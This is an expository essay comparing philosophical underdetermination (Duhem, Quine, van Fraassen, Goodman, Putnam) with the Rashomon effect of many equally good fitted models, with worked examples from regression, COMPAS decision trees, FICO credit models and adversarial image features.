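# Underdetermination and the Rashomon effect: when many theories or fitted models account for the same data

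## Underdetermination, the Rashomon effect, and how the two compare

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence does not settle which theory to believe. Philosophers of science have argued about it for more than a century, mostly with physics in mind. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers routinely encounter something similar when they fit many different models to one dataset and find that a good number do about equally well. Leo Breiman, in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. However, a set of well-fitting models differs from a set of rival theories in ways that change what one can conclude from it.

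The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* opens with an example about buying fruit. Someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, which would have cost $12, but six combinations remain possible: ten apples and no oranges, eight apples and one orange, and so on to no apples and five oranges. The total spent doesn't favour any of these over the others. Each combination contains a different number of pieces of fruit, so also knowing that number would be enough to identify the right one.

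Scientists face the same problem in a less tidy form. Suppose that children who play violent video games also behave more aggressively in the playground. The games might make them aggressive, aggressive children might seek out the games, or bullying at home or school might push children towards both. Each explanation predicts the correlation, so we can't use the correlation to decide among them. More data of the same kind would not help much here either. We would need a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment.

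### Two kinds of underdetermination

Philosophers use "underdetermination" for two problems. The first, holist underdetermination, arises when a prediction fails. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, pointed out in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis predicts nothing on its own. Physicists derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments, surroundings and much else. When the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

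Duhem's example was a test of what light is. If light consisted of fast particles, the accepted theory predicted that it would travel faster in water than in air. If it consisted of waves, it should travel faster in air. Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds, and physicists concluded from the result that light travels faster in air and consists of waves. Duhem replied that the experiment had shown only that the particle theorists' assumptions could not all be true. If physicists had cared enough about the particle theory, he thought, they could have changed some other assumption and built an optics that agreed with Foucault's result.

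This happens in practice, and there is no general rule for handling it. Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the mechanics, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and in 1846 found Neptune. The mechanics also gave a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury, and astronomers tried the same repair, proposing a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun, but no such planet exists. Einstein's general relativity, which replaced Newton's mechanics, eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

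In the middle of the twentieth century, W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. He pictured beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and then seems to see none, may revise their belief about the houses, about what brick looks like, or about which street they are on. Larry Laudan objected that this establishes very little, because being able to keep any belief by changing enough others does not make it reasonable to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the objection is less decisive than it looks, because on Quine's account the standards of reasonable revision are also beliefs in the web and can be revised too.

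Contrastive underdetermination is the worry that when a theory accounts for the evidence, another theory, incompatible with the first, accounts for it equally well. Duhem saw this problem too. Refuting one of two contradictory theorems in geometry proves the other, but refuting the particle theory of light doesn't prove the wave theory, because light might be neither particles nor a wave but something nobody has thought of. John Stuart Mill had already written that, besides the two conflicting hypotheses people sometimes have, there are "probably a thousand more" that human minds are not fitted to conceive.

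Solving the holist problem of underdetermination does not solve the contrastive one, or vice versa. A physicist who knew which assumption to blame for a failed prediction would still not know whether another theory fits the evidence as well as the favoured one. The Rashomon effect is closer to the contrastive problem because both concern several accounts that fit the same data.

Ties also differ in how long they last. A transient tie holds only for the evidence available now, as with the apples and oranges before anyone counts the fruit. A permanent tie would survive all possible evidence. It is easy to mistake a transient tie for a permanent one. Laudan complained more broadly that people defend a weak form of underdetermination and then draw conclusions that only a strong form would support.

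### Theories that no observation can separate

A permanent tie requires empirically equivalent theories, which make exactly the same predictions about everything observable. Bas van Fraassen gave an example in 1980 using Newton's physics, where gravitational forces depend on the masses of bodies and the distances between them, and forces produce accelerations. Suppose we add one constant velocity v to everything in the universe, so that a body at position x(t) is instead at x(t) + vt. The distances between bodies do not change, so neither do the forces. A constant velocity adds no acceleration, so the laws still hold. Observers cannot detect the added velocity, because they move with everything else and have nothing outside the universe to measure against.

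Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at rest. But Newton's laws plus "the universe is at rest" predict precisely what the same laws predict when joined to "the universe is moving at v", for any v at all. That gives infinitely many theories, each contradicting the others, with no possible observation to tell them apart. (Van Fraassen's own position, constructive empiricism, is that science need only aim at truth about what is observable.)

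The philosopher Kyle Stanford questions how much this example proves, because the rivals differ only in a claim for which Newton's theory itself implies there could be no evidence. A sensible Newtonian can drop the claim about absolute velocity and lose nothing, and someone who picked the wrong velocity would still be right about nearly everything else. There are also general recipes for producing a rival to any theory. André Kukla's is to suppose that the world obeys the theory whenever anyone is observing it and behaves differently otherwise. Stanford replies that such rivals only repeat Descartes' skeptical argument about a deceiving demon, and threaten belief in tables as much as belief in electrons.

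Better examples exist, but they are few. John Earman points to general relativity, which permits universes with different overall shapes that no observer could tell apart, not even one who lived forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of science decline to generalise from a handful of cases in highly mathematical physics. They first ask to see a competing theory, a demand that Philip Kitcher phrases as "give us a rival explanation" and that is easy to meet in statistics.

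### Breiman's many good models

Breiman described a split in his own profession. By his estimate, 98% of statisticians assumed a mathematical form for the process that produced the data, fitted its parameters, and drew conclusions about nature from the result. He called this data modelling. The rest, along with a new community of computer scientists, treated the process as unknown and looked only for a function that predicted well on new cases. He called this algorithmic modelling, and had come to favour it after thirteen years as a consultant.

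Leo Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against data modellers, who valued their method for giving a simple, understandable picture of how inputs affect outcomes. Suppose there are 30 possible predictors and an analyst wants the best linear equation that uses five. There are 142,506 possible sets of five, each with its own regression. Analysts usually report the regression with the smallest residual sum of squares, which is the total of the squared gaps between predicted and actual values. But in general, many of the other equations come within 1% of that minimum.

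He gave three such equations as an illustration. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27; the second uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22; the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice. A reader of the first equation would conclude that variable 12 matters a great deal, but the other two equations omit it.

The Rashomon effect occurs in decision trees and neural networks as well as in linear equations. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3% of the data before growing a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction), he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error on test data. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. One remedy he offered was to average over many competing models, which often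 improves accuracy but gives up the single readable picture that data modellers wanted.

### The Rashomon set and a worked example

Later researchers turned the observation into a definition. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, start from a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a given depth, and a loss L(f) that measures how badly a model f fits the training data. Write L* for the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves, and ε for a tolerance that the analyst picks. The Rashomon set is then

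{f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε},

which is to say, every model in the class whose loss is within ε of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. For a finite class the sizes are simple counts, and for a continuous one they are volumes. The ratio runs from 0 to 1 and gives the fraction of the class that counts as good.

Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives two nearly identical predictors as the first illustration of the effect, and it is easy to put numbers to the idea. Suppose a coach wants to predict how far people throw a ball from their height and their arm span. Rescale both measurements to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.99. Suppose also that the truth is

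distance = height + arm span + noise,

with the distance measured from the average throw and noise of variance 1.

Because the correlation is 0.99, the average squared gap between height and arm span is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02. The equation (1 + t) × height + (1 − t) × arm span shifts weight from one predictor to the other as t changes. Its predictions differ from the best ones by t × (height − arm span), so its mean squared error is 1 + 0.02t². Setting t = 1 removes arm span from the equation but raises the error only from 1 to 1.02.

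| Equation | Weight on height | Weight on arm span | Mean squared error | Prediction for height 1, arm span 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Height only | 2 | 0 | 1.02 | 2 |
| Arm span only | 0 | 2 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Height, less some arm span | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.045 | 2.5 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, the Rashomon set includes an equation that gives arm span zero weight and another that gives height zero weight. Raising the tolerance to 0.05 adds equations in which longer arms shorten the predicted throw. At the tighter tolerance, the two weights must add up to between about 1.86 and 2.14, but the fit only loosely constrains how that total is divided between them.

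The last column is for a person whose height is one standard deviation above average and whose arm span is exactly average. The equations make very different predictions for this person, but this barely affects the error because the data include almost no such people. A gap of one standard deviation between the two measurements is about seven times the typical gap.

The example also shows how much the ratio depends on the class. If t ranges from −5 to 5 in equations of the form above, the tolerance of 0.02 admits values from −1 to 1, and the Rashomon ratio is 0.2. If t ranges from −50 to 50, the same equations are admitted but the ratio falls to 0.02. Published ratios therefore need to be read with care. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, put even large Rashomon sets of decision trees at around 10⁻³⁷ % of the trees in the class, while Parikh reports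 ratios above 10% on benchmark datasets. Both credit Semenova and colleagues for the figure, but the two numbers can't describe the same class measured in the same way.

### Counting the trees

For a long time nobody could list a whole Rashomon set for an interesting class of models. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) did it for small decision trees in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. They score a tree by its share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each leaf (each end point of the tree), which keeps the trees small. The set contains every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, builds trees piece by piece and works out the best score that any completion of each partial tree could reach. If that score misses the threshold, the algorithm discards the partial tree and all its completions.

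One of their datasets is COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants that journalists at ProPublica released in 2016 while investigating a commercial risk score of the same name. The version Xin and colleagues used has 6,907 people and twelve yes-or-no features covering sex, age, juvenile record and number of prior offences. The penalty was 0.01 per leaf, so an extra leaf must correct about 69 predictions to offset its penalty.

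*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for browsing the Rashomon set for this problem. At a tolerance of 5%, the set has 1,365 trees. (Parikh reports over 1,000 trees within 1% of the best, but the published count of 1,365 is for the looser tolerance.) More than half of the trees split first on prior offences, and all of them use that information somewhere. Many use age or sex, but 33 use neither, which matters a good deal to anyone choosing a tree to inform bail decisions.

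The number of good models is defined only once a tolerance is chosen, and it is very sensitive to that choice. At 10%, with the same penalty, the running time and rate that Xin and colleagues report imply roughly 265,000 trees. At 15%, with the penalty halved, there are about 10¹².

A Rashomon set can also include different kinds of model. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, fitted seven standard methods to a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, where the task is to predict who will default on a loan. Accuracy on held-out data ranged only from about 70% to 74%. They then scrambled one variable at a time and recorded the ratio of the new loss to the original, so 1.18 means an 18% increase and 1.00 means the model was not using the variable. The table gives the results for four of the models. AUC is the chance that a model ranks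 a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

| Model | AUC | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The models differ less in AUC than AUC varies from one test split to the next, but they differ considerably in how much they rely on each variable. Logistic regression relies most on a borrower's revolving credit burden, which the additive model does not use. The credit variables probably overlap in the information they carry, much as height and arm span do, so a model can get the same information from different variables.

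### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The Rashomon effect resembles contrastive underdetermination in that several accounts fit the same body of evidence, and the evidence does not determine which to choose. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that data modellers could not determine which model generated the data. In one respect the statistical case is stronger, because critics of underdetermination ask for actual rivals, not merely possible ones, and TreeFARMS produces thousands of them.

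The first difference is that van Fraassen's Newtonian theories tie exactly, while Rashomon models tie within a tolerance that the analyst chooses. A model belongs to the Rashomon set if it predicts nearly as well as the best one, so it can belong even when the evidence counts against it. For example, with 100 throwers, the data can fix t only to within about 1.4 either way, which is too imprecise to tell whether height alone matters, or arm span alone, or both. With 5,000 throwers, the margin shrinks to about 0.2, and we can clearly reject the height-only equation in favour of equal weights. But the height-only equation's error is still only 1.02, so it stays in the Rashomon set at a tolerance of 0.02.

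The two also differ in the evidence they cover. Empirical equivalence concerns every possible observation, whereas researchers normally compute a Rashomon set from one sample. Semenova and colleagues also define a "true" Rashomon set, based on a model's expected loss over the whole population instead of its loss on the sample, but they note that nobody can explore it in practice. Even the true set refers to a single population. In another population, where arm span and height are less closely correlated, models that tied in the first will no longer perform equally well. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) connects the effect to what machine-learning researchers call underspecification, and in that work, as Parikh summarises it, neural networks with similar test scores behaved very differently once the data changed. Many Rashomon ties are therefore temporary, though how many depends on what causes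 them.

The analyst fixes the class F in advance, and everything about the Rashomon set depends on that choice. This makes the statistical problem far more tractable than the philosophical one, because an algorithm can search all of a well-defined class. But even a complete list of good decision trees includes no other kind of model. Mill's thousand unconceived hypotheses lie outside any class that someone has already written down, so enumerating the models in such a class gives no information about them.

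Rashomon models often disagree about observable cases, which empirically equivalent theories never do. Parikh cites a finding by Marx and colleagues that more than 10% of individuals may be classified differently depending on which good model is used. Two models can have the same total error but make their errors on different people. This matters most to a defendant or a loan applicant, and it has no counterpart in van Fraassen's example, where no one's measurements depend on the velocity of the universe.

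Some pairs of models come closer to the philosophers' case. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats multiplicity in models' predictions separately from multiplicity in the basis for those predictions. Two models might give the same output for every input but compute it differently. Semenova and colleagues count such a pair as two members of the Rashomon set, and define a second ratio, the pattern Rashomon ratio, in which the pair counts as one. The two models are empirically equivalent for the task, but the difference between them may be trivial. For example, a tree that splits on age and then prior offences can compute exactly the same function as one that splits in the reverse order, and it would be odd to call them rival theories of crime.

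Something like holist underdetermination arises here too, although the definition of a Rashomon set hides it. The COMPAS data record who was *arrested* within two years of release, while Wang and colleagues describe the outcome as whether a person is likely to reoffend. If a tree predicted reoffending poorly, the fault might lie with the tree, the sample, or the assumption that arrests track offences. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) makes the general point that data are a proxy for the real world and lose information at several stages. A Rashomon set takes the data, the labels and the loss as given and varies only the model, so it leaves out Duhem's question of which of these to doubt.

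### Why a fitted model is not yet a theory

Even after those adjustments, the two would still differ, because a theory makes claims about the world and a fitted model doesn't have to. When physicists said that light was a wave in a medium, "wave" and "medium" had meanings, so the statement was true or false regardless of how anyone used it. The equation "distance = 2 × height" is, to begin with, only a rule for turning one number into another. "Distance = 2 × arm span" is another such rule. Both work nearly as well as the best one, and so far they are just two ways of estimating the same distance, so they don't contradict each other.

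The two equations become rivals when someone interprets them, for instance by taking the weight on arm span as the effect of having longer arms. One equation then implies that longer arms help and the other that they make no difference, and at most one can be right. Breiman complained that statisticians made this kind of interpretation without noticing. He wrote that conclusions from a fitted model "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism." In his example, a study of university salaries fitted a linear equation with gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient passed the usual significance test, and people accepted that as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a linear equation described how the university set pay.

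How close the Rashomon effect comes to underdetermination thus depends on what people want from their models. In the data-modelling tradition, an equation is offered as an account of how nature works, so a large Rashomon set is a case of contrastive underdetermination, at least until better evidence arrives. Someone who only wants predictions need not worry about which model is true. Semenova and colleagues remark that in machine learning "our goal is not necessarily to find out the truth".

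Getting from a fitted model to a theory is harder with neural networks. The variables in a regression or a small decision tree have names that people gave them, such as age or prior offences. A network computes many intermediate quantities between its input and its output that training leaves unnamed. Someone has to work out what these quantities stand for, if anything, before asking whether two networks represent different theories or whether one of them conflicts with a human theory.

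Suppose researchers manage this for some network and find that its concepts do not match human ones. They could interpret the mismatch in three ways. The network's concepts might be a different but equally valid way of dividing up the same world. They might be an improvement, capturing something that human concepts miss or blur, in which case people would do well to learn them. Or the two sets of concepts might be incommensurable, a term Thomas Kuhn made famous in his work on scientific revolutions. Claims that use the network's concepts could then not be fully stated in human terms, and what looks like a disagreement about the world would be at least partly a failure of translation.

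## The view that several ways of dividing up the world are equally valid

A carving is a way of dividing the world into objects, properties and kinds. Some philosophers hold that more than one carving can be correct, even when they give conflicting accounts of what exists, and that nothing in the world makes one of them the real one. If they are right, a neural network whose concepts differ from ours need not have made a mistake or found something that people missed. W. V. O. Quine, Nelson Goodman and Hilary Putnam each defended a version of this view at some point but disagreed about what it commits us to.

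### Quine's rival systems of the world

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, wrote about total theories of nature, not single branches of science. He had earlier claimed that even all possible observations leave room for theories that contradict each other. The 1975 paper weakened that claim, as Adeel (2015) recounts in *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination*. Quine took a theory to imply a set of conditionals about what people will observe given certain observed conditions. If there were only finitely many of these conditionals, we could list them all and use the list as our theory. Every empirically equivalent theory would imply the whole list, so none could contradict it.

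But a theory of nature may imply infinitely many conditionals, and scientists may find no finite statement that implies exactly those. They would then have to include extra material about things nobody observes. Quine called this material stuffing, and wrote that "there is some freedom of choice of stuffing". Two theories with different stuffing could agree on every observation and still contradict each other. He added that subtly redefining the terms of one theory might turn it into the other, but that nobody might ever find the right redefinition.

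In 1975 Quine rejected the view that, if such a pair of theories turned up, one would be true and the other false but we would never know which. His reasoning, quoted in Bergström's *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, was that there is no truth to be had from a standpoint outside every theory, so scientists should go on calling their own theory true, and the other one false where the two conflict. He later called this the sectarian line. The alternative, which he called ecumenical, is to count both theories as true.

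Quine went back and forth between the two positions for years. In 1981 he proposed removing any contradiction between rival theories by respelling a shared term in one of them. Bergström illustrates this with two theories, one implying that neutrinos have mass and the other that they don't. If we write "neuttrino" in one of them, the contradiction disappears, and we can accept both as true descriptions of one world. But in the same essay Quine also wrote that people should call a theory true only while they are using it. By 1986 he had returned to this "sectarian" view. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) he admitted that he had "vacillated", and decided that the issue was only a question of words.

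That book has a more interesting example, which Quine took from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In one theory, space is infinite and solid bodies keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere, and bodies shrink as they move away from its centre. Rulers and surveyors shrink too, so measurement doesn't reveal the shrinkage. Quine held that both theories fit all possible observations. But the finite theory relies on the term "centre of space", which has no counterpart in the infinite theory, so a change of spelling won't turn one into the other.

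Poincaré concluded that there is no fact about which geometry physical space has, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*. Suppose surveyors measure the angles of a triangle between three mountaintops and get a total of 180 degrees. They could conclude that space is Euclidean, or that space is curved and some force disturbs the light travelling between the peaks. Poincaré thought that scientists settle the question by adopting the convention that keeps physics simple.

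Even on his ecumenical view, Quine would not call a rival theory true if it was much clumsier than ours, and would dismiss its unfamiliar terms as meaningless. Nor would he combine two equally elegant theories, since the result would have a larger vocabulary and predict nothing new. Bergström objects that if both theories are true then so is their conjunction, and finds it unintelligible to accept each theory but refuse the two together. This seems right. A physicist might decline to use the combined theory because it is cumbersome, but that is no reason to deny that it is true. Quine can't easily draw this distinction between usefulness and truth, because he had already counted clumsiness against a rival's truth.

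Throughout, he held that the rivals describe a single world. He compared them to two ways of measuring the diameter of a sphere that nobody can get inside. We can grip it with calipers, or measure its circumference with a tape and divide by pi.

### Goodman's many worlds

In *Ways of Worldmaking*, Goodman (1978) gave up the idea that there is only one world. He used "version" for any description or depiction, including scientific theories, everyday talk and paintings, and argued that many different versions are right. We cannot say what the world is like apart from all versions, because any answer is another version. He thought we could therefore treat the right versions themselves as our worlds.

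Much of the book is about how people make one version of the world out of another. They split things up or group them together. They leave things out, as when a digital thermometer that reads in tenths of a degree cannot show any temperature between 90 and 90.1. They also change what counts as important, so two versions may contain exactly the same classes of things and differ only in which classes they treat as relevant. This last difference matters for machine learning because a network could respond to categories that people can describe but never use.

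Goodman thought that a version can be wrong, and he wrote that "a willingness to welcome all worlds builds none." He required a right version to fit with its own rules and with the beliefs that people are unwilling to give up. He also thought that a scientist looks for system, simplicity and scope as well as truth.

Goodman's argument for many worlds starts from truths that conflict, such as that the earth rotates while the sun stays still and that the sun moves around a motionless earth. He objected to the answer most people would give, that each is true relative to a frame of reference, because it discards the content of both statements. "The earth rotates relative to the sun" and "the sun revolves relative to the earth" both reduce to a formula for how the spatial relations between the two bodies change over time, and the formula doesn't attribute motion to either body.

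The example is weaker than he needs, because the earth's rotation has detectable effects. The earth bulges at the equator, and a long pendulum slowly changes the direction of its swing. Physicists can treat the earth as stationary, but they must then add centrifugal and Coriolis forces to get the right predictions, so the two descriptions differ in more than the choice of a fixed point.

His example from geometry avoids this problem. One system for describing a square region of a plane treats every point as a combination of a vertical line and a horizontal line. Another treats points as basic, not made of anything else. Both systems work. We could reconcile them by saying only that each point *corresponds* to a pair of crossing lines in the first system and to no such combination in the second, but then we would no longer be saying what a point is. Goodman thought the same would happen with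 lines, regions and space itself. He wrote that "the onion is peeled down to its empty core" once we remove everything on which right versions disagree.

In *Notes on the Well-Made World* (1984), Goodman argued that contradictory versions cannot both be true of the same world, because anything follows from a contradiction and every version would then be true of it. He therefore assigned conflicting true versions to different worlds, all of them actual. These worlds have no location relative to each other, since space and time order things within a world. He defended the claim again in *On some worldly worries* (1993).

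Goodman went further and said that people make these worlds, including the stars. We made the Big Dipper by picking out some stars and naming the group, and he thought that in a similar sense we made stars by deciding which glowing clouds of gas to count as stars. Putnam replied in *Irrealism and Deconstruction* that anyone who learns what "the Big Dipper" means learns which stars are in it, but someone can understand the word "star" and still wonder whether Sirius is really a giant light bulb. People created the concept of a star, with its partly arbitrary boundaries, but they didn't make it apply to Sirius. A pluralist can accept Putnam's point, which implies that people choose how to divide up the world and the world then determines which statements using that division are true.

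### Three objects or seven

Putnam called his position conceptual relativity. He asked us to imagine a world that contains only two black atoms and one red one. The obvious count is three objects. But some logicians also count any collection of atoms as an object, just as most people count a wall made of bricks as an object. They would count seven: the three single atoms, the three pairs and the trio. (With n atoms there are 2ⁿ − 1 objects.) Putnam thought that both answers were equally true and that there was no further question about how many objects there *really* are.

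People who use one scheme can understand people who use the other. For example, the seven-object scheme includes objects that are partly red and partly black (two of the pairs and the trio), while the three-object scheme has none. But "some object is partly red and partly black" in the first scheme corresponds to "there is a red object and there is a black object" in the second, and the two sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances.

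A critic could accept all of this and deny that it has any consequences for reality. If one shopper says there is one thing in the basket, a box of eggs, and another says there are twelve, we conclude only that "thing" is a loose word. The critic might add that the two schemes are not equally valid, because the seven objects include the original three and so the first scheme may just be incomplete. Putnam answers that this objection assumes there is a complete list of all the objects there are, and he thinks the idea of such a list makes no sense. If he is right, the schemes are equally valid. However, the counting example doesn't establish that he is right, because someone who believes in a complete list can describe the example just as easily.

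Putnam's example from physics is harder to dismiss in this way. Physicists who work on quantum fields sometimes describe a system as a superposition of states of a field (a quantum state formed by adding those states together). When they draw Feynman diagrams, they sometimes describe the same system as a superposition of infinitely many arrangements of particles. The particles are not a subset of the fields, so neither description looks like an incomplete form of the other. Putnam says both are legitimate ways of talking about one real system.

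### Whether the schemes really conflict

An obvious objection is that two schemes can't both be true if they conflict, and if they don't, they are compatible descriptions of the same world, like a map of roads and a map of rainfall, with no deep difference between them.

The philosopher Donald Davidson pressed the first half of the objection against Goodman, and Quine came to agree with him. By their standards, someone who says both that points are parts of space and that they are not has contradicted themselves, however useful both ways of talking may be. Goodman avoided the contradiction by saying that the two statements are true of different worlds. Quine thought it extravagant to multiply worlds in this way. It also creates a problem for pluralism, because if each version is true only of its own world, the versions are no longer rival accounts of the same thing.

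Putnam replied that Davidson and Goodman both wrongly assume that two sentences conflict whenever they appear to. In one version of geometry a point is a basic part of space, while in another it is a limit, which mathematicians can define as a set of ever-smaller spheres with a common centre. Physicists can make exactly the same predictions with either version. They can also match each interesting sentence of one version, such as "between any two points on a line there is a third", with a sentence of the other that describes the same situation. The word "point" has a different use in each version, so someone who switches versions does not contradict themselves.

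This answers the first half of the objection by accepting much of the second. Putnam agrees that the schemes are compatible and denies only that this makes them uninteresting. His reason is that philosophers have long supposed that the world comes already divided into objects and properties, which a perfect science would list. He argues that this picture is false if equally good schemes divide the world into different objects. Physicists learn nothing new about space from this philosophical conclusion, and it doesn't help anyone decide which of two conflicting theories is right.

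The finite and infinite theories of space are a better case for the pluralist, if Quine describes them correctly. If their terms are spelled carefully, the theories do not contradict each other, but neither can be translated into the other sentence by sentence, so they are not obviously one theory in two notations. Bergström points out that Quine was unsure how to classify them, and at about the same time called them incompatible in one place and compatible in another. Bergström also doubts that scientists would ever accept that two such theories were equally good. There are no exact standards for weighing simplicity against scope or precision, and scientists dislike ties, so they would keep looking until they had persuaded themselves that one theory was better. If so, the absence of equally good rival theories from the history of science would not show that there can't be any.

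Differences of emphasis also survive the objection. A librarian can shelve the same books by author or by subject. The two arrangements don't conflict, and anyone can work out one from the other, but they make different questions easy to answer. Few people would dispute this modest pluralism, and it may be the kind that applies most often to machines, since two learners can track different features of the same images without either being wrong.

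### A theory of gravity for Martians

Stephen Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow brought a similar view, which they called model-dependent realism, to a wide audience in *The Grand Design* (2010). They argued that we have access to reality only through models, and that it is pointless to ask whether a model is real; we can ask only whether it agrees with observation. When two models agree with observation equally well, we may use whichever is more convenient. Their best-known example is a goldfish in a curved bowl. An object moving in a straight line outside the bowl appears to the fish to follow a curve. The fish could still work out laws that correctly predicted the motion. These laws would be more complicated than ours, but Hawking and Mlodinow considered simplicity a matter of taste.

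In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (2018), the statistician Giles Hooker and the philosopher Cliff Hooker replace the fish with a learning algorithm. They suppose that Newton had never found the law of gravity but could train an algorithm on astronomical data. He then looks inside the trained system for what its treatment of the various planets and moons has in common. They think he would probably find numerical relationships that took hundreds of pages to print and that only the machine could use, rather than an inverse square law.

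Suppose a Martian or a future robot says it is comfortable with the hundreds of pages. If we deny that it has an interpretable theory of gravity, we seem to mean only that *we* find the theory hard to follow. Hooker and Hooker ask whether a model is interpretable just because its parts suit human perception and action, or whether there is some standard that doesn't depend on the species. They leave this open. One proposal is that a theory is interpretable if it specifies what kinds of thing exist, but they reply that we would still have to ask whether those things need to be intelligible to us.

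This is also a problem for Quine, who was willing to reject an empirically equivalent rival if it was grotesquely cumbersome. The Martian theory certainly looks cumbersome to humans, but if a Martian finds it no harder than we find Newton's law, Quine's reason for dismissing it depends on who is judging. A defender of Newton could reply that length is not merely a matter of taste, because the inverse square law applies without change to solar systems that nobody has observed, whereas hundreds of pages of relationships fitted to our own planets might not. But this reply is about evidence, and it counts against the Martian theory only if that theory makes false predictions elsewhere.

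Hooker and Hooker discuss the Martian, but their main concern is what they call naked prediction, meaning numbers with no account of what exists. They think machine learning usually offers this kind of prediction. In their view, the algorithms do not present a different ontology (a different account of what things there are) but "offer none at all".

The two cases are easy to confuse because both involve a system that people can't read. A Martian who believes the long theory makes claims about the world, perhaps that it contains quantities we have no words for. Those claims might conflict with ours or translate into them, so we can ask whether the two theories are equally valid. A system that only turns past positions of Mars into future ones makes no such claims. Like the equations for throwing distance before anyone interprets them, it isn't a rival to any theory, even if its forecasts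 match Newton's exactly. Naked prediction therefore supports the view that science can do without a carving of the unobservable world, which is different from the view that several carvings are equally valid.

Hooker and Hooker take that view seriously, even though they end up defending realism. They examine the advantages usually claimed for interpretable models and find that most are matters of convenience. For example, a model in terms of forces describes what could happen as well as what does, but someone who only wants forecasts doesn't need to know what could happen. They suspect that systems whose behaviour changes abruptly may be an exception, because tiny rounding errors can then lead to very different results, but they don't regard this as conclusive. Their remaining reason for wanting an ontology is that people value understanding what sort of world they live in.

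It is less clear that trained networks have no ontology. Hooker and Hooker say that the layers between a network's input and output mostly have no meaning that anyone could assign. That is an empirical claim, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability investigate by trying to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out. Even a system that finds meaningful patterns internally might still be a naked predictor to its users.

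### Image features that people cannot see

In 2019 researchers found evidence that the image classifiers of the time relied on patterns in their data that people don't recognise. The evidence came from adversarial examples, which are images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these errors, which many researchers had regarded as bugs in the classifiers, were due to non-robust features. These are patterns that help to predict the right label but that a slight alteration can change, whereas robust features, such as the outline of an animal, survive the alteration.

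To test this, they altered a picture of a dog, for example, until a trained classifier labelled it a cat, though a person would still see a dog. They put the picture in a new training set with the label "cat", did the same for the other pictures, and trained a new classifier on that set. In one version of the experiment they chose the false labels at random, so a person who studied the set would learn nothing about how to label animals. In the other they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so a person would learn to call dogs cats.

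The classifiers trained on these sets still did well on new, ordinary pictures. They could not have learned this from the visible content, so they must have learned it from the non-robust features, which were all that the alterations had added. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training pictures, the classifiers were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images, so these features had been contributing to the classifiers' success.

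Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks what kind of thing the features are. They help to predict the labels of new images, so they are not random noise. They also explain why an image that fools one classifier often fools another with a different design and different training data. We may miss them only because our eyesight is too coarse, or because we can't take in a pattern spread thinly across a whole picture. Buckner asks whether we would use them to sort things into kinds if we could see them.

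That depends on whether they are real patterns or artefacts, meaning by-products of how people collected or processed the data. Suppose that most of the photographs of ships came from one model of camera, which left a faint grain in every image. The grain would predict "ship" very well, even in new photographs from the same source, but nobody who knew where it came from would think it was part of what makes something a ship. Testing on more images of the same kind can't show whether a pattern is a grain like this or a fine texture that ships really have. New photographs from a different camera would help.

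A later paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), suggests that the non-robust features are of two types. Some are artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with robust features. Others are small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but tend to occur with the features that people use, as a fine texture might occur with visible fur. The second type may be easier to interpret than it appears, and would be more a finer-grained view of something familiar than a foreign concept. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples are bugs that exploit blind spots in one particular network and don't use predictive features at all.

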